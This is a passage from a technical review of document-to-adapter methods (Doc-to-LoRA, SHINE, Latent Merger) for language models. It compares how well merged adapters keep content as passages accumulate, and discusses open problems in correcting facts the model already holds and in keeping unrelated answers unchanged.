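| Mean of the weight changes, cut to rank 8 | 48.5 / 22.0 / 15.5 | 44.6 / 29.3 / 23.6 |
| Mean of the latents | 47.6 / 25.2 / 18.6 | 45.4 / 30.6 / 23.5 |
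| Latent Merger | 50.7 / 29.8 / 21.0 | 50.2 / 39.8 / 30.2 |
| Separate adapter for each passage | 66.8 | 56.8 |

Latent Merger scores 7 to 20 points higher than plain addition for Doc-to-LoRA and 30 to 40 points higher for SHINE. Addition is a weak baseline, though, and the gain over the compressed mean is only 2 to 8 points for Doc-to-LoRA and 6 to 11 for SHINE. Some of the Doc-to-LoRA baselines also look odd. The full mean of two weight changes scores 24.1, half the score of its own rank-8 approximation. With SHINE the two score almost the same, so the scaling may have differed in the Doc-to-LoRA tests.

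Merging still loses most of the content as documents accumulate. With 50 passages, Latent Merger scores 13.0 for Doc-to-LoRA, barely above the model's 10.6 with no adapter. SHINE's merged adapter retains more, scoring 21.5 against 5.0 with no adapter.

The strong alignment resembles the component that MEND-style output gradients share, which UltraEdit removes by subtracting a running mean. A similar fix here would be to include the shared part once and sum only the parts specific to each document. Yang and colleagues did not try this, but Devine and colleagues' Internalizer does something similar, with a separate block for whatever every adapter needs. They report no test without that block, and the block did not prevent the collapse at 32 chunks.

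### Correcting a fact the model already holds

These experiments mostly test whether a model can learn information it lacked, but a correction has to replace an answer the model already gives. A model that scores 10.6 on SQuAD without the passages has few existing answers for an adapter to override. None of the documents in Doc-to-LoRA's tests contradicts what the model has learned, and Yang and colleagues say they did not test conflicting sources.

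A known problem with generated adapters is that they can conflict with the model's existing knowledge. Liu and colleagues cite *The Override Gap* (Cheng, Shi and Li, 2026) for its analysis of these conflicts.

The nearest evidence on locality is unfavourable. Charakorn and colleagues generated adapters from text unrelated to the SQuAD questions. An adapter made from a single sentence telling the model that it is a useful assistant lowered its score to 0.096, compared with 0.201 when the same sentence was in the prompt. For a book chapter, the score was 0.126 with the adapter and 0.175 with the chapter in the prompt. Context distillation caused no such loss.

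Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the network has learned to treat every question as being about the document, because it was trained only on such questions. They suggest adding unrelated questions to the training data, as MEND and PropMEND already do. The published tests of Doc-to-LoRA do not measure reliability, generality or locality for a changed fact.
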